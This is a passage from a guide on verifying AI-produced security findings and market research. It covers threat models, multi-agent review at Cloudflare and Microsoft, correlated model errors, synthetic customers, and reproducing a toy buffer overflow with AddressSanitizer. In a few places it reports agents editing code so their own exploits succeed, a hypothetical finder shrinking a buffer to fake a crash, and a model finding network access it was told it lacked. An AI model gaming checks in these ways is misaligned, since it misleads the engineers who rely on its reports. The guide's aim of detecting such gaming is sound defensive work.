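AI scanners can apply such a list themselves. *not a security issue* (2026) describes a scan of curl in which the tool found a function that calls itself without limit. The tool built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed the program. It filed the result as an ordinary bug because curl's policy excludes attacks that require control over the user's configuration or command line. The bug was real and worth fixing, but it didn't need an urgent private report.

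Documentation can also turn an ordinary bug into a vulnerability. The same post contrasts two functions that don't behave as documented. One should return an empty value after an error but throws an exception instead, which is a bug. The other should remove dangerous code from web pages but doesn't, which is a vulnerability because other programmers relied on the documented behavior for security.

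### Is it already known?

The next step is to search the project's security notices, bug tracker and list of changes. Linux developers say a significant part of the reports they get are about bugs they have already fixed, so they ask reporters to at least confirm that the relevant code hasn't changed since the version they examined.

Comparing the code matters because a search of published vulnerabilities can miss an unannounced fix. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that a model trained on a project's past code changes may present as new a flaw that the developers quietly fixed years ago. No vulnerability database would list the flaw, but the current source code would show the repair.

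A search can also miss reports that are still private. The Linux security team finds that when someone discovers a bug with AI, other researchers tend to report the same bug, often on the same day. It therefore tells reporters to treat AI-found bugs as public knowledge, but to keep the reproducer private until a maintainer asks for it. This is a reason to ask the maintainers early, before spending a week on a proof.

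If a vulnerability is "already fixed", the maintainers don't need to write a new patch, but users may still be at risk. A company that still runs the old version remains exposed until it updates.

### How Apache used threat models to limit its scans

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, tried applying threat models before its scans rather than afterwards. In August 2026 it scanned 230 code repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the committees of 75 projects, covering more than 180 repositories, each described before the scan which components matter, which boundaries must hold, whom the software trusts and what is out of scope. The foundation's security team then checked every description against the code.

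Scanning with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scanning without one, because the AI did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. The threat models also let the projects limit findings to those in scope, which saved maintainers time. Some out-of-scope findings evidently got through, since the foundation plans extra reviews to remove them.

The foundation reports "low levels of false positives" but gives no count of findings, real or false, and doesn't explain how it compared the costs. Anthropic donated the scanning capacity. The result is encouraging, but nobody can use it to calculate how much precision a threat model adds.

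Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) gives two figures from security teams that Anthropic has worked with. One team found that 90% of the model's findings were exploitable when the threat model was well defined. Another had a 40% false positive rate even though its demonstrations worked, because the developers considered the bugs outside their threat model. Anthropic doesn't name the teams, and it sells the model they used. Systems with good documentation may also be easier to analyse for other reasons.

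A threat model can be short. The Apache Software Foundation points to Apache Commons, a set of code libraries. Under its model, giving the libraries possibly malicious input is unsafe unless it is documented as safe. The *Threat Model* (2026) for Apache APISIX, a gateway that passes web traffic on to other services, is much longer. The APISIX maintainers treat outside clients as untrusted and administrators as trusted, and they list recurring reports that they will close.

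One of those reports concerns APISIX's default administrator key, which is printed in the public documentation. Whoever installs APISIX is supposed to replace it, so the maintainers close reports about it as "operator-misconfig". That is fair if the question is whether APISIX has a flaw. But a company that kept the published key and opened the administration interface to the internet has an urgent vulnerability, so it needs its own threat model and can't simply adopt the maintainers' exclusions.

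An exclusion can also be wrong. The maintainers of Apache Magpie (2026), a set of AI-agent tools for running software projects, tested their draft on about 40 past bug reports, code changes and scanner alerts. They had to narrow three of its claims, after which the model no longer excluded any problem that the project had fixed. Any project with a record of old bugs can run the same test with little effort, although a model adjusted to fit 40 old cases may still fail on a new one. Magpie's maintainers also have a sensible rule that nobody may close a report based on an assumption that a maintainer hasn't confirmed.

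### Does the market source exist, and does it support the figure?

The founder's $1.2 billion figure needs the same check as the function in the curl report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents are fabricated. Clicking the link exposes most of these, but a link can also be dead because a real page has moved.

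A link can work even though the source doesn't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on biomedical questions, almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of 4,649 real citations didn't support the claim attached to them. Another AI model judged this from titles and abstracts alone, so it may have missed support in the full text of some papers. The rate for market research could be higher or lower, but the founder still has to find the number in the source and check which country, year and products it covers.

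Suppose the founder finds the $1.2 billion figure in a market-research firm's press release, where it refers to patient-communication software in every kind of clinic worldwide. In that case, the model used a real figure for the wrong market.

The founder should also find out who first produced the number, how, and what they sell. Ten articles that repeat one press release count as one source. The $128,000 estimate in Stenberg's slides, for instance, came from a company that sells an alternative to the scanners it criticised. If a research firm keeps its method behind a paywall, the founder cannot tell whether its number is a measurement or a guess.

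### Does a count from the bottom up agree?

The founder can also estimate the market independently, by multiplying the number of possible customers by what each would pay. Suppose a professional register lists 80,000 independent dental practices in the founder's country. If every one of them subscribed, they would pay

80,000 × $99 × 12 = $95 million a year

That is about 8% of the model's figure. Working backwards is even quicker. At $1,188 a year per practice, a $1.2 billion market would need about a million practices, more than twelve times as many as there are. If half of the 80,000 practices already get reminders from their booking software, about $48 million remains.

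The bottom-up figure also has errors. The register may include practices that have closed, and the assumption about booking software is a guess. But the founder can see each assumption and correct it, which isn't possible with a single total.

The decision barely depends on the answer. If the founder needs 150 customers to make a living, that is fewer than one practice in 500, a tiny share of either market. The count would matter if it were only 300 practices, because the founder would then need half of them.

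### Ranking the assumptions

The model's two sentences of advice rest on several assumptions, most of them unstated. The founder can guess how likely each one is to be wrong and how that would affect the plan.

| Assumption | Chance that it is wrong | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enough practices will pay $99 a month | 60% | There is no business at this price |
| Many practices lack good reminders | 50% | The founder must displace a product that practices already have |
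| Owners care enough about missed appointments to change how they work | 30% | Few will pay at any price |
| The service can read the practice's appointment calendar | 30% | Receptionists must enter every appointment by hand |
| The founder can reach the owners at about $100 each | 25% | Each sale costs too much |
| Privacy law allows the messages | 10% | The founder must redesign or drop the service |
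| The market is worth $1.2 billion | Almost 100% | Nothing changes |

The percentages are guesses, useful mainly for comparison. The assumption about payment comes first, and the model offered no evidence for it. The most impressive number in the model's answer is almost certainly wrong, but it comes last because nothing depends on it.

The order of the checks also depends on how much time and money each one takes. The founder can spend an afternoon on the manufacturers' websites finding out what the common booking programs already do and whether they let other software read their calendars. If most of them include free reminders, the founder can drop the idea before contacting any practices. A privacy lawyer can answer the legal question for a fee. The founder has to interview owners to learn whether they care about missed appointments, and can find out whether practices will pay $99 only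 by making them an offer they can accept or refuse.

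## What a second AI model or a simulated customer can and cannot settle

The founder could also ask a model to play 40 practice owners and see how they react to the $99 offer. An engineer could ask a second model to review a vulnerability report that the first one wrote. Either check takes minutes and costs a few dollars, so it makes sense to try it before paying for a real test. Neither replaces that test, because a second model often makes the same mistakes as the first, and a simulated customer doesn't spend any money.

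### How a second model tries to disprove a finding

Suppose a model claims that any customer can read another customer's report by changing the name in the web address. An engineer who asks a second model whether this is right invites it to agree. A better approach is to give the second model the claim and the code and ask it to show that the claim is false.

The second model then looks for anything that would stop the attack. It follows the request from the web address to the database and checks whether an earlier function compares the name with the customer's account. If it finds such a check, it has to give the file and line so the engineer can confirm the objection within a minute. A verdict such as "the code looks safe" gives the engineer nothing to confirm, so the finding should stay in the queue.

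The instructions matter because models often accept a claim they could have refuted. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested models on code audits in which they also received notes from an automated analysis tool, some of them false. The models rejected 70% to 81% of the notes that raised false alarms, but only 43% to 50% of those that gave false assurances by calling vulnerable code safe. When told to check each claim in the notes, one model, deepseek-chat, refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The comparison is rough because the first set of figures covers several models, but an explicit instruction to check seems to help most with false assurances.

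It also helps to hide the first model's reasoning from the model that checks it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a written-up finding can bias the model that judges it. Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a multi-round review that takes this precaution. In the first round, one agent argues that the flaw is real, and two others that see only the claim try to refute it. The finding goes forward if neither produces a refutation based on the code and the first agent has a plausible attack. Later rounds add more agents, a test on the running software and a critic that uses another developer's model. Over 31 days, this process rejected about 135 of 171 candidate vulnerabilities.

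### Cloudflare's two-stage system

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company scanned 128 of its code repositories. In the first stage, some agents map each application, while others, called hunters, each look for one class of attack. To file a finding, a hunter must state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. An ordinary program then checks that the cited files exist, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding. This validator can't file findings of its own, so it has no incentive to confirm one.

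Cloudflare also demands a demonstration that works on the original code, because agents sometimes edit the software to make their own exploit succeed.

The second stage runs on a different model. It merges duplicates and searches the company's configuration and documentation to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production. It also drafts a fix, which a person must review.

| Step | Findings |
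|---|---|
| Hunters' raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Survived the first stage | 12,057 |
| Entered the second stage, with some from another scanner | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers to act on | 7,245 |

The first stage removed 42% of the candidates, but not all of those were false. Some were duplicates, some needed a person to reproduce them, and Cloudflare sent others elsewhere. In the second stage, duplicates outnumbered all other removals by almost five to one. Much of the system's work is therefore removing duplicates, which saves engineers time but doesn't make the remaining findings more reliable.

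Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers confirmed, so readers can't calculate the system's precision. The validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to better information from the mapping agents, but a more lenient validator would produce the same drop. Cloudflare also declines to estimate how many real flaws the system misses.

### Microsoft's MDASH

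Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a similar system, code-named MDASH, with more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Auditor agents scan the code for possible flaws. Debaters then argue for and against each one, focusing on whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. After the system merges duplicates, provers build an input that should trigger the bug and run the program on it.

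If a debater can't refute a finding, Microsoft considers the finding more credible. How much credibility the finding gains depends on how good the debater is at refuting false findings. Suppose 95% of real findings survive the debate. If 20% of false ones also survive, survival multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or almost five. If 80% of false ones survive, the odds increase by a factor of only about 1.2. Microsoft doesn't publish these rates.

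Microsoft does publish results for MDASH as a whole. The system found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private device driver, with no false positives. On old versions of two Windows components, it rediscovered 27 of 28 confirmed vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft cautions that these tests are retrospective and cover few cases. Its researchers also designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have made past cases easier to find. The 16 new Windows vulnerabilities that MDASH found are better evidence that it works on unfamiliar problems.

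None of these results shows how much the debate contributed. Microsoft attributes the 27 rediscovered flaws partly to the provers. Many findings in that component look interesting until someone tries to build the log file that would trigger them, so Microsoft's engineers wrote a tool for building such files.

### Why two reviewers can be little better than one

Suppose two reviewers each pass 20% of false findings. If their errors are unrelated, both will pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. But if the second reviewer passes 60% of the false findings that the first one passed, both will pass 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, three times as many.

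The table applies this to 1,000 findings, 200 of them real. Each reviewer passes 90% of the real ones. Both two-reviewer rows use the simplifying assumption that the reviewers miss real findings independently.

| Review | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One model | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Two models with unrelated errors | 162 | 32 | 84% |
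| Two models with shared errors | 162 | 96 | 63% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers pass shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share that both pass = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

With two 20% error rates, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The 12% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

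Gorbett and colleagues measured real correlations by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false statements. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as from its written answers. By one internal measure, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, two reviewers with 20% error rates would both accept about 10% and 8% of false claims, respectively.

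Switching to another developer's model helps a little, but the gain was unreliable in the actual data. On a second internal measure, models from different families shared slightly more false verdicts than models from the same family. Using a more accurate reviewer helps more. At a correlation of 0.36, two reviewers that each pass 10% of false claims would both pass only about 4% of them.

An engineer can expose some shared errors by also asking the models about the opposite claim. In one example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model judges separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the engineer can detect the error without knowing the answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. The rest stayed hidden because both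 models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

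Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. People also often disagree about the sentences in these questions, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable.

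*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) avoids that difficulty by using mathematics problems with definite answers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting can't help with those problems because no model has the right answer. Every model failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

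Stronger models have since replaced most of the ones in these tests. The newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds. None of the three studies measured how often models accept the same false vulnerability report, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a security team should expect.

Agarwal describes one such case, in which ten agents reviewed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and all ten confirmed it. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to altered ones. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The software returned identical values in the two cases with a wrong key, so an attacker would have learned nothing. The reviewers had all made the same false assumption about what happens when an altered message has the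 right format.

### Real flaws that a reviewer rejects

Reviewers can also agree to reject a real flaw. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed one in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they believed an attack would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Agarwal overrode them after an agent with a different task found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the flaw now has an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Agarwal didn't measure how many other real flaws the process rejected.

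Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, measured this trade-off for flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. With a model confirming the alerts, they could keep 90.5% of the real flaws at 60.0% precision, or 63.5% at 66.5% precision. They reviewed the alerts by hand instead.

It is safer to use the model to gather information and something else to make the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a tool called EVIDENT that works this way. A model reconstructs the relevant surrounding code for each warning, and conventional analysis software then determines whether the error can occur. The tool's developers tested it on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. When they had the model make the final decision instead, the tool began to discard real bugs.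 EVIDENT also recovered a confirmed vulnerability that both a model-run filter and human reviewers had missed.

A team that can't build such a tool can use the second model to decide which findings to test first. The team should discard a finding only after someone has confirmed the second model's objection, and it should test a random sample of the rejected findings to see how many are real.

### Surveys that simulated customers have matched

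A *synthetic customer* is an AI model prompted or trained to answer as a customer would. A *digital twin* is a synthetic customer built to imitate one particular person.

Some of the most favourable results come from Bain, a consultancy that builds synthetic customers for its clients. Bain took an old study in which people chose between versions of a product with different features and prices. It built digital twins of the respondents from what the client, a consumer technology company, already knew about them, excluding the study itself. In a test with a sample of 1,500 and Google's Gemini 3.0, the twins did the same tasks and reproduced about 90% of the key outcomes. Bain doesn't say what counts as a key outcome or which ones the twins got wrong. It advises companies to use synthetic customers alongside human research, mainly to narrow down options.

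*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product, from 1 to 5. The researchers, from Colgate-Palmolive and the data firm PyMC Labs, found that when they asked models for a number, the answer was usually 3, the midpoint. So they asked for a sentence instead and used software to compare it with five reference sentences, one for each rating.

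To judge the results, they split each survey's respondents in half and measured how well the two halves' average ratings correlated across the 57 products. The synthetic customers reached 90% of that correlation, which is a good result for models that saw no survey data.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about sales. The surveys recorded what people said they would buy, and the products' average scores from real respondents hardly differed, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Nearly every product looked promising, so the surveys were little help in predicting which ones would fail.

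Maier and colleagues also tested the model without telling it the customer's age, income or other details. The spread of ratings then matched people's answers even more closely, but the correlation fell to 50% of the maximum. The model rated almost everything highly, as people do, but its ratings were a poorer guide to which products people preferred. Realistic-looking answers can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between products.

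### How well a model can imitate one person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model's simulation of a person improves when it has detailed information about them. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also answered surveys and played games for real money. In a November 2026 update, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict answers they had withheld from it. The table shows the results for a long-running survey of social attitudes.

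| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's score by people's own consistency, which here gives 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% by the same method. The simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. A model given only demographic facts, like many synthetic customers, closed almost none of it.

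The interviews didn't help in the games, where choices affected how much people earned. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics were off by 0.27 on average, and those from interviews and surveys by 0.29. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. These games were about sharing and trust, which is very different from buying software, but they are the closest the study comes to a purchase.

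*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test at Columbia University. The researchers started with *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. They invited these people back for 19 new studies and gave the same questions to each person's digital twin. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy for individuals was 74.8%, almost the same as the 74.6% for a model given only demographic facts.

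The twins' group averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers calculated is roughly the error to expect from asking ten real people. A founder could reduce the error from a small sample by asking more people, but using more twins with the same bias would give the same wrong average.

Most of these twins ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but no set-up raised the correlation above 0.23. Park and colleagues' results give some reason to expect better from newer models with good data. Their simulations, built from interviews and surveys, agreed more with the real person than with a generic simulation, while the Columbia twins agreed more with the generic one.

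### Too little variety and too much goodwill

The twins' answers varied less than people's in 94% of the outcomes in the Columbia study. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers from demographic simulations was 70% of that for real people, and adding interview and survey data raised it to 87%.

This matters to a founder because the first buyers are often unusual. Suppose the amounts dental practices would pay for the reminder service are normally distributed, with an average of $60 a month and a standard deviation of $34. About 12.5% of practices would then pay $99, which is just enough customers to break even. If a simulation gets the average right but shrinks the standard deviation by 30%, only about 5% of the simulated practices will pay $99, and the founder will drop the idea.

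Synthetic customers can also give overly favorable answers. The Columbia twins gave more socially desirable answers than people did, and they rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive. A founder who sells software therefore has reason to be wary of favorable answers from synthetic customers.

Simulated customers also exaggerate differences. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments, and simulations based on demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Using interviews and surveys reduced the factor to 4.9. The simulations still ranked the five effects well, so they may help a founder choose which of several pitches to test first. But the founder shouldn't use them to estimate how many extra sales the best pitch will bring.

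### A demand curve that rises with the price

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) tests whether simulated shoppers respond sensibly to prices. In a version updated in November 2025, Gui and Toubia varied the prices of 40 grocery and household products from zero to twice the usual amount. About 1,000 people said whether they would buy at the prices they saw, and GPT-4o mini answered 50 times for each product and price.

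People's willingness to buy fell as the price rose. In the model's answers, willingness to buy first rose and then fell, so a company that trusted those answers might have concluded that raising a low price would increase sales.

This happened because the prompt left out other details of the shopping trip, and the model's assumptions about them changed with the price. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in those details, a higher price led it to assume that competing products cost more, that the shopper had paid more last time and that the product would keep for longer. A real experiment avoids this problem because the researchers change the price and keep everything else the same.

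Adding demographic details improved the curve but did not fully correct it. Telling the model about the experiment, including that the price varied, improved the results for every model tested. A founder who simulates reactions to $49, $99 and $149 should therefore explain in each prompt that only the price differs. Even a perfect result would only match survey answers, since nobody in the human experiment bought anything.

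### Why matching an old survey doesn't predict sales of a new product

A model's training data may include the results of an old study. In a classic experiment on default options, the Columbia twins showed a strong tendency to keep the preselected choice, as people do. In a new experiment on the same tendency, people showed it but the twins did not. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data included accounts of the classic version. A company's private survey is a safer test, but if the product has since gone on sale, the training data may include its reviews.

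Success on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones either. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small model trained on survey data with Anthropic's general models. On the kinds of survey it had trained on, the small model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, against 82.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.9% for Opus 5.5. On new questions it was less accurate than both. Its predicted shares put 4.7% of answers in the wrong category, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Questions about a really new product are also new, and may be much harder than the ones tested here.

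The old survey may also have been wrong about sales. People tend to overstate what they would pay, and a model that imitates their answers will copy the exaggeration. If 30% of people say they will buy and 10% do, a perfect simulation of the survey will predict 30%.

A convincing test would use products released after the model's training ended, record the simulation's forecasts before each launch, and compare them with purchases. It would have to include products that failed and show that the forecasts were more accurate than a simple guess based on similar products. None of the studies above did this.

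Without such a test, the founder can't know how often a simulated survey approves good ideas and bad ones. Suppose it approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. For the earlier product with a 30% chance of success, a gain of $200,000 and a loss of $60,000, building only after approval would earn

0.3 × 0.6 × $200,000 − 0.7 × 0.4 × $60,000 = $19,200

on average. That is $1,200 more than building without a check, while the trial sale was worth $25,800. The simulated survey would still be worth the few dollars it costs, but a founder who always obeyed it would abandon 40% of the good ideas.

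The founder of the reminder service can learn more from simulated owners by asking for objections than by counting approvals. If the question of whether the service works with an owner's booking program comes up in several simulated conversations, the founder can look that up the same afternoon and answer it in the pitch. A simulated owner's promise to subscribe doesn't count towards the five sales out of 40.

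## Reproducing a reported vulnerability

Ten AI agents agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw, and three test cases on the compiled library proved them wrong. A vulnerability report that survives every check on paper still needs the same treatment, so an engineer has to run the software and see whether the flaw occurs. A mistake in an early step can invalidate all the later ones, so the order matters:

1. Confirm that you have permission to test the target.
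2. Isolate it from other systems.
3. Pin the exact version.
4. Build it from source code that nobody has edited.
5. Choose an *oracle*, a mechanical signal that shows whether the claimed effect happened.
6. Run the reproducer.
7. Repeat it.
8. Run controls: a harmless input and, if one exists, a fixed version.
9. Have someone else repeat the test from a clean start.

An invented program called Badge, which prints name badges for conference visitors, can serve as the example. Version 1.3 reserves 12 bytes of memory for a name and copies the letters there one at a time:

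```c
char *badge = malloc(12);
int i = 0;
while (name[i] != '\0') {
    badge[i] = name[i];
    i++;
}
badge[i] = '\0';
```

The last line adds a zero byte to mark the end of the name, which leaves room for 11 letters. The code doesn't check the length. A model generates this finding: "In Badge 1.3 with default settings, a visitor who enters a name of 12 or more letters can make the program write past the end of its memory."

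### Permission, isolation and the exact version

The engineer can download Badge and attack a copy on a spare machine. Typing the same name at a real conference's check-in desk could crash a service that people are using, and may be illegal without the organisers' permission. If the spare machine is rented, the company that owns it may also have rules about testing. Many cloud and AI providers block or slow down automated security probing by default, so *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) advises security teams to agree on authorised testing beforehand.

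A stranger's reproducer could delete files or steal passwords, so it belongs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which untrusted code can run without harming other systems. Lightweight sandboxes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. Anthropic's deployment guide warns that a kernel flaw could let code escape, and recommends a virtual machine or a tool called gVisor where that risk matters. Elastic, a search-software company, uses two virtual machines for the bug reports it receives. One analyses reports and never runs untrusted code, while the other runs the reproducers and has no access to the archive of reports.

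The sandbox needs a network connection only during set-up, to download and build the software. One team that worked with Anthropic told a model it had no network access when it did, and the model discovered it could download files from GitHub. The engineer therefore has to cut the connection in the sandbox's settings, and should keep passwords and access keys out of the sandbox.

Another of those teams got a false finding because its agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the company used. An engineer noticed the mismatch only by reading the log. The team now pins every library to its production version.

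The version of the programming language can also matter. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that a Rust program broke the language's rules by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. An agent compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report.

The engineer should build the program with the settings its developers use for releases. Debug builds often contain extra checks that stop the program when, for instance, a number grows too large. In the released version, the number may wrap around to a small value without causing a crash. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation's security team, which uses AI agents to look for bugs in the blockchain's software, repeatedly gets false findings based on crashes that occur only in debug builds.

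### How AddressSanitizer detects a memory error

A crash is an unreliable test for the bug in Badge. With a 12-letter name, the program writes the zero byte one place past the end of the reserved memory. On many systems that place is unused padding, so the program prints the badge as usual, and anyone waiting for a crash would wrongly dismiss the finding.

AddressSanitizer, developed at Google (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012), detects the stray write itself. The engineer compiles the program with the option `-fsanitize=address`, which makes the compiler insert a check before almost every read and write. The program then stops with an error report if it touches memory it shouldn't.

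The checks consult a record called *shadow memory*, which holds one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. A value of 0 means that the program may use all eight. A value k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k, and a negative value means that it may use none. AddressSanitizer also surrounds each reserved block with forbidden areas called redzones. If Badge's 12 bytes start at an address divisible by eight, the record looks like this:

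| Position in memory | What the program may use | Shadow value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | All eight bytes | 0 |
| 8 to 15 | The first four bytes | 4 |
| 16 to 23 | Nothing (redzone) | Negative |

For accesses smaller than eight bytes, the program raises an alarm if

k ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + size of the access > k

An 11-letter name puts its zero byte at position 11. 11 mod 8 is 3, and 3 + 1 = 4, which is not greater than 4, so nothing happens. A 12-letter name puts the zero byte at position 12. 12 mod 8 is 4, and 4 + 1 = 5, which is greater than 4, so the alarm goes off.

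When a program frees a block of memory, AddressSanitizer marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse, which exposes code that goes on using the block. It can miss an access so far beyond the end of a block that it skips the redzone and lands in another block the program is allowed to use. It can also miss a use of a freed block that happens after the memory has been reallocated.

False alarms are much rarer. According to LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, the tool doesn't produce them, except that an extra check on containers such as lists can misfire if the engineer compiled only part of the program with AddressSanitizer. The manual says the tool typically makes a program run half as fast, which is acceptable in a test.

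The error AddressSanitizer reports also has to match the claim, because the tool stops at the first error, which could come from an unrelated bug earlier in the program. The error report gives the kind of error, the line that caused it and the place where the program reserved the memory. For Badge, it should show a one-byte write by the last line of the excerpt, just past a 12-byte block. The engineer must also generate this output personally, since the false HTTP/3 report to curl included debugger output too.

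### Running the reproducer and the controls

The reproducer for Badge is a file that contains a 12-letter name. The engineer runs it several times and then changes one thing at a time. If Badge 1.4 rejects names that are too long, the results should be:

| Name entered | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Prints the badge | Prints the badge |
| Any 11 letters | Prints the badge | Prints the badge |
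| Any 12 letters | AddressSanitizer alarm | Rejects the name |

The 11-letter name is a stricter control than "Ada" because it differs from the attack by only one letter. If it also sets off the alarm, the report's explanation is wrong, even if Badge has some other memory error.

If the 12-letter name still causes an alarm in version 1.4, the fix may be incomplete, or the alarm may have a different cause. Version 1.4 probably contains other changes, so the fairest comparison is version 1.3 with only the length check added. The same comparison later helps to test a proposed patch.

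Someone who didn't write the reproducer should then run it on a fresh copy. Baxevanis's team doesn't count anything as a finding until this works. The team also records what produced each reproducer and for which version of the code, so that anyone can run it again months later. Sims suggests recording what the attacker controlled, which security boundary the attack crossed and what damage the test demonstrated, rather than the theoretical worst case.

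### How Anthropic's harness builds, finds and verifies

Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) automates much of this procedure for C and C++ programs. A harness is software that runs AI agents and tests their results. This one starts its agents only inside a gVisor sandbox unless the user overrides the restriction, and it blocks all network traffic except to Anthropic's model.

In the build stage, the harness compiles the program with AddressSanitizer and saves it, with everything it needs to run, as a container image.

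In the find stage, several agents work in parallel, each in its own container. They read the source code, create malformed inputs and run the program until one input crashes it three times out of three. For Badge, an agent would save a file with a 12-letter name.

In the verify stage, a separate agent called the grader tries to reproduce the crash in a fresh container. It receives only the proof of concept, here the file with the name, and not the finder's reasoning. Suppose the finder had cheated by shrinking Badge's memory from 12 bytes to 4, so that "Alice" crashed it. In the grader's container, the program would still have 12 bytes and "Alice" would print normally.

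The grader can't catch every mistake. If both containers come from an image with the wrong version of a library, a false finding caused by that version will pass both stages. A crash can also be real but impossible for an attacker to trigger. A later stage of the harness checks for this.

Security teams working with Anthropic found that adding a reviewer who tries to disprove each finding roughly halved the share of findings that attackers couldn't exploit. When the reviewer also had to build a working proof, the false positive rate fell to near zero. Anthropic gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but running the code plausibly removes most of the errors that reviewers share.

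Engineers can adapt the harness to other languages by replacing the AddressSanitizer alarm with another signal. Anthropic suggests an exception (an error that stops normal execution), a planted file or a network request to an address the tester controls.

### XBOW's validators for web flaws

Many web flaws don't crash anything. When one customer can read another's report, the site sends a normal page to the wrong person, with no error. Czarniak, who works for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, therefore separates flaws that can be confirmed by a crash from those that require knowing who should be allowed to do what. Agents are much better at confirming flaws that cause a crash.

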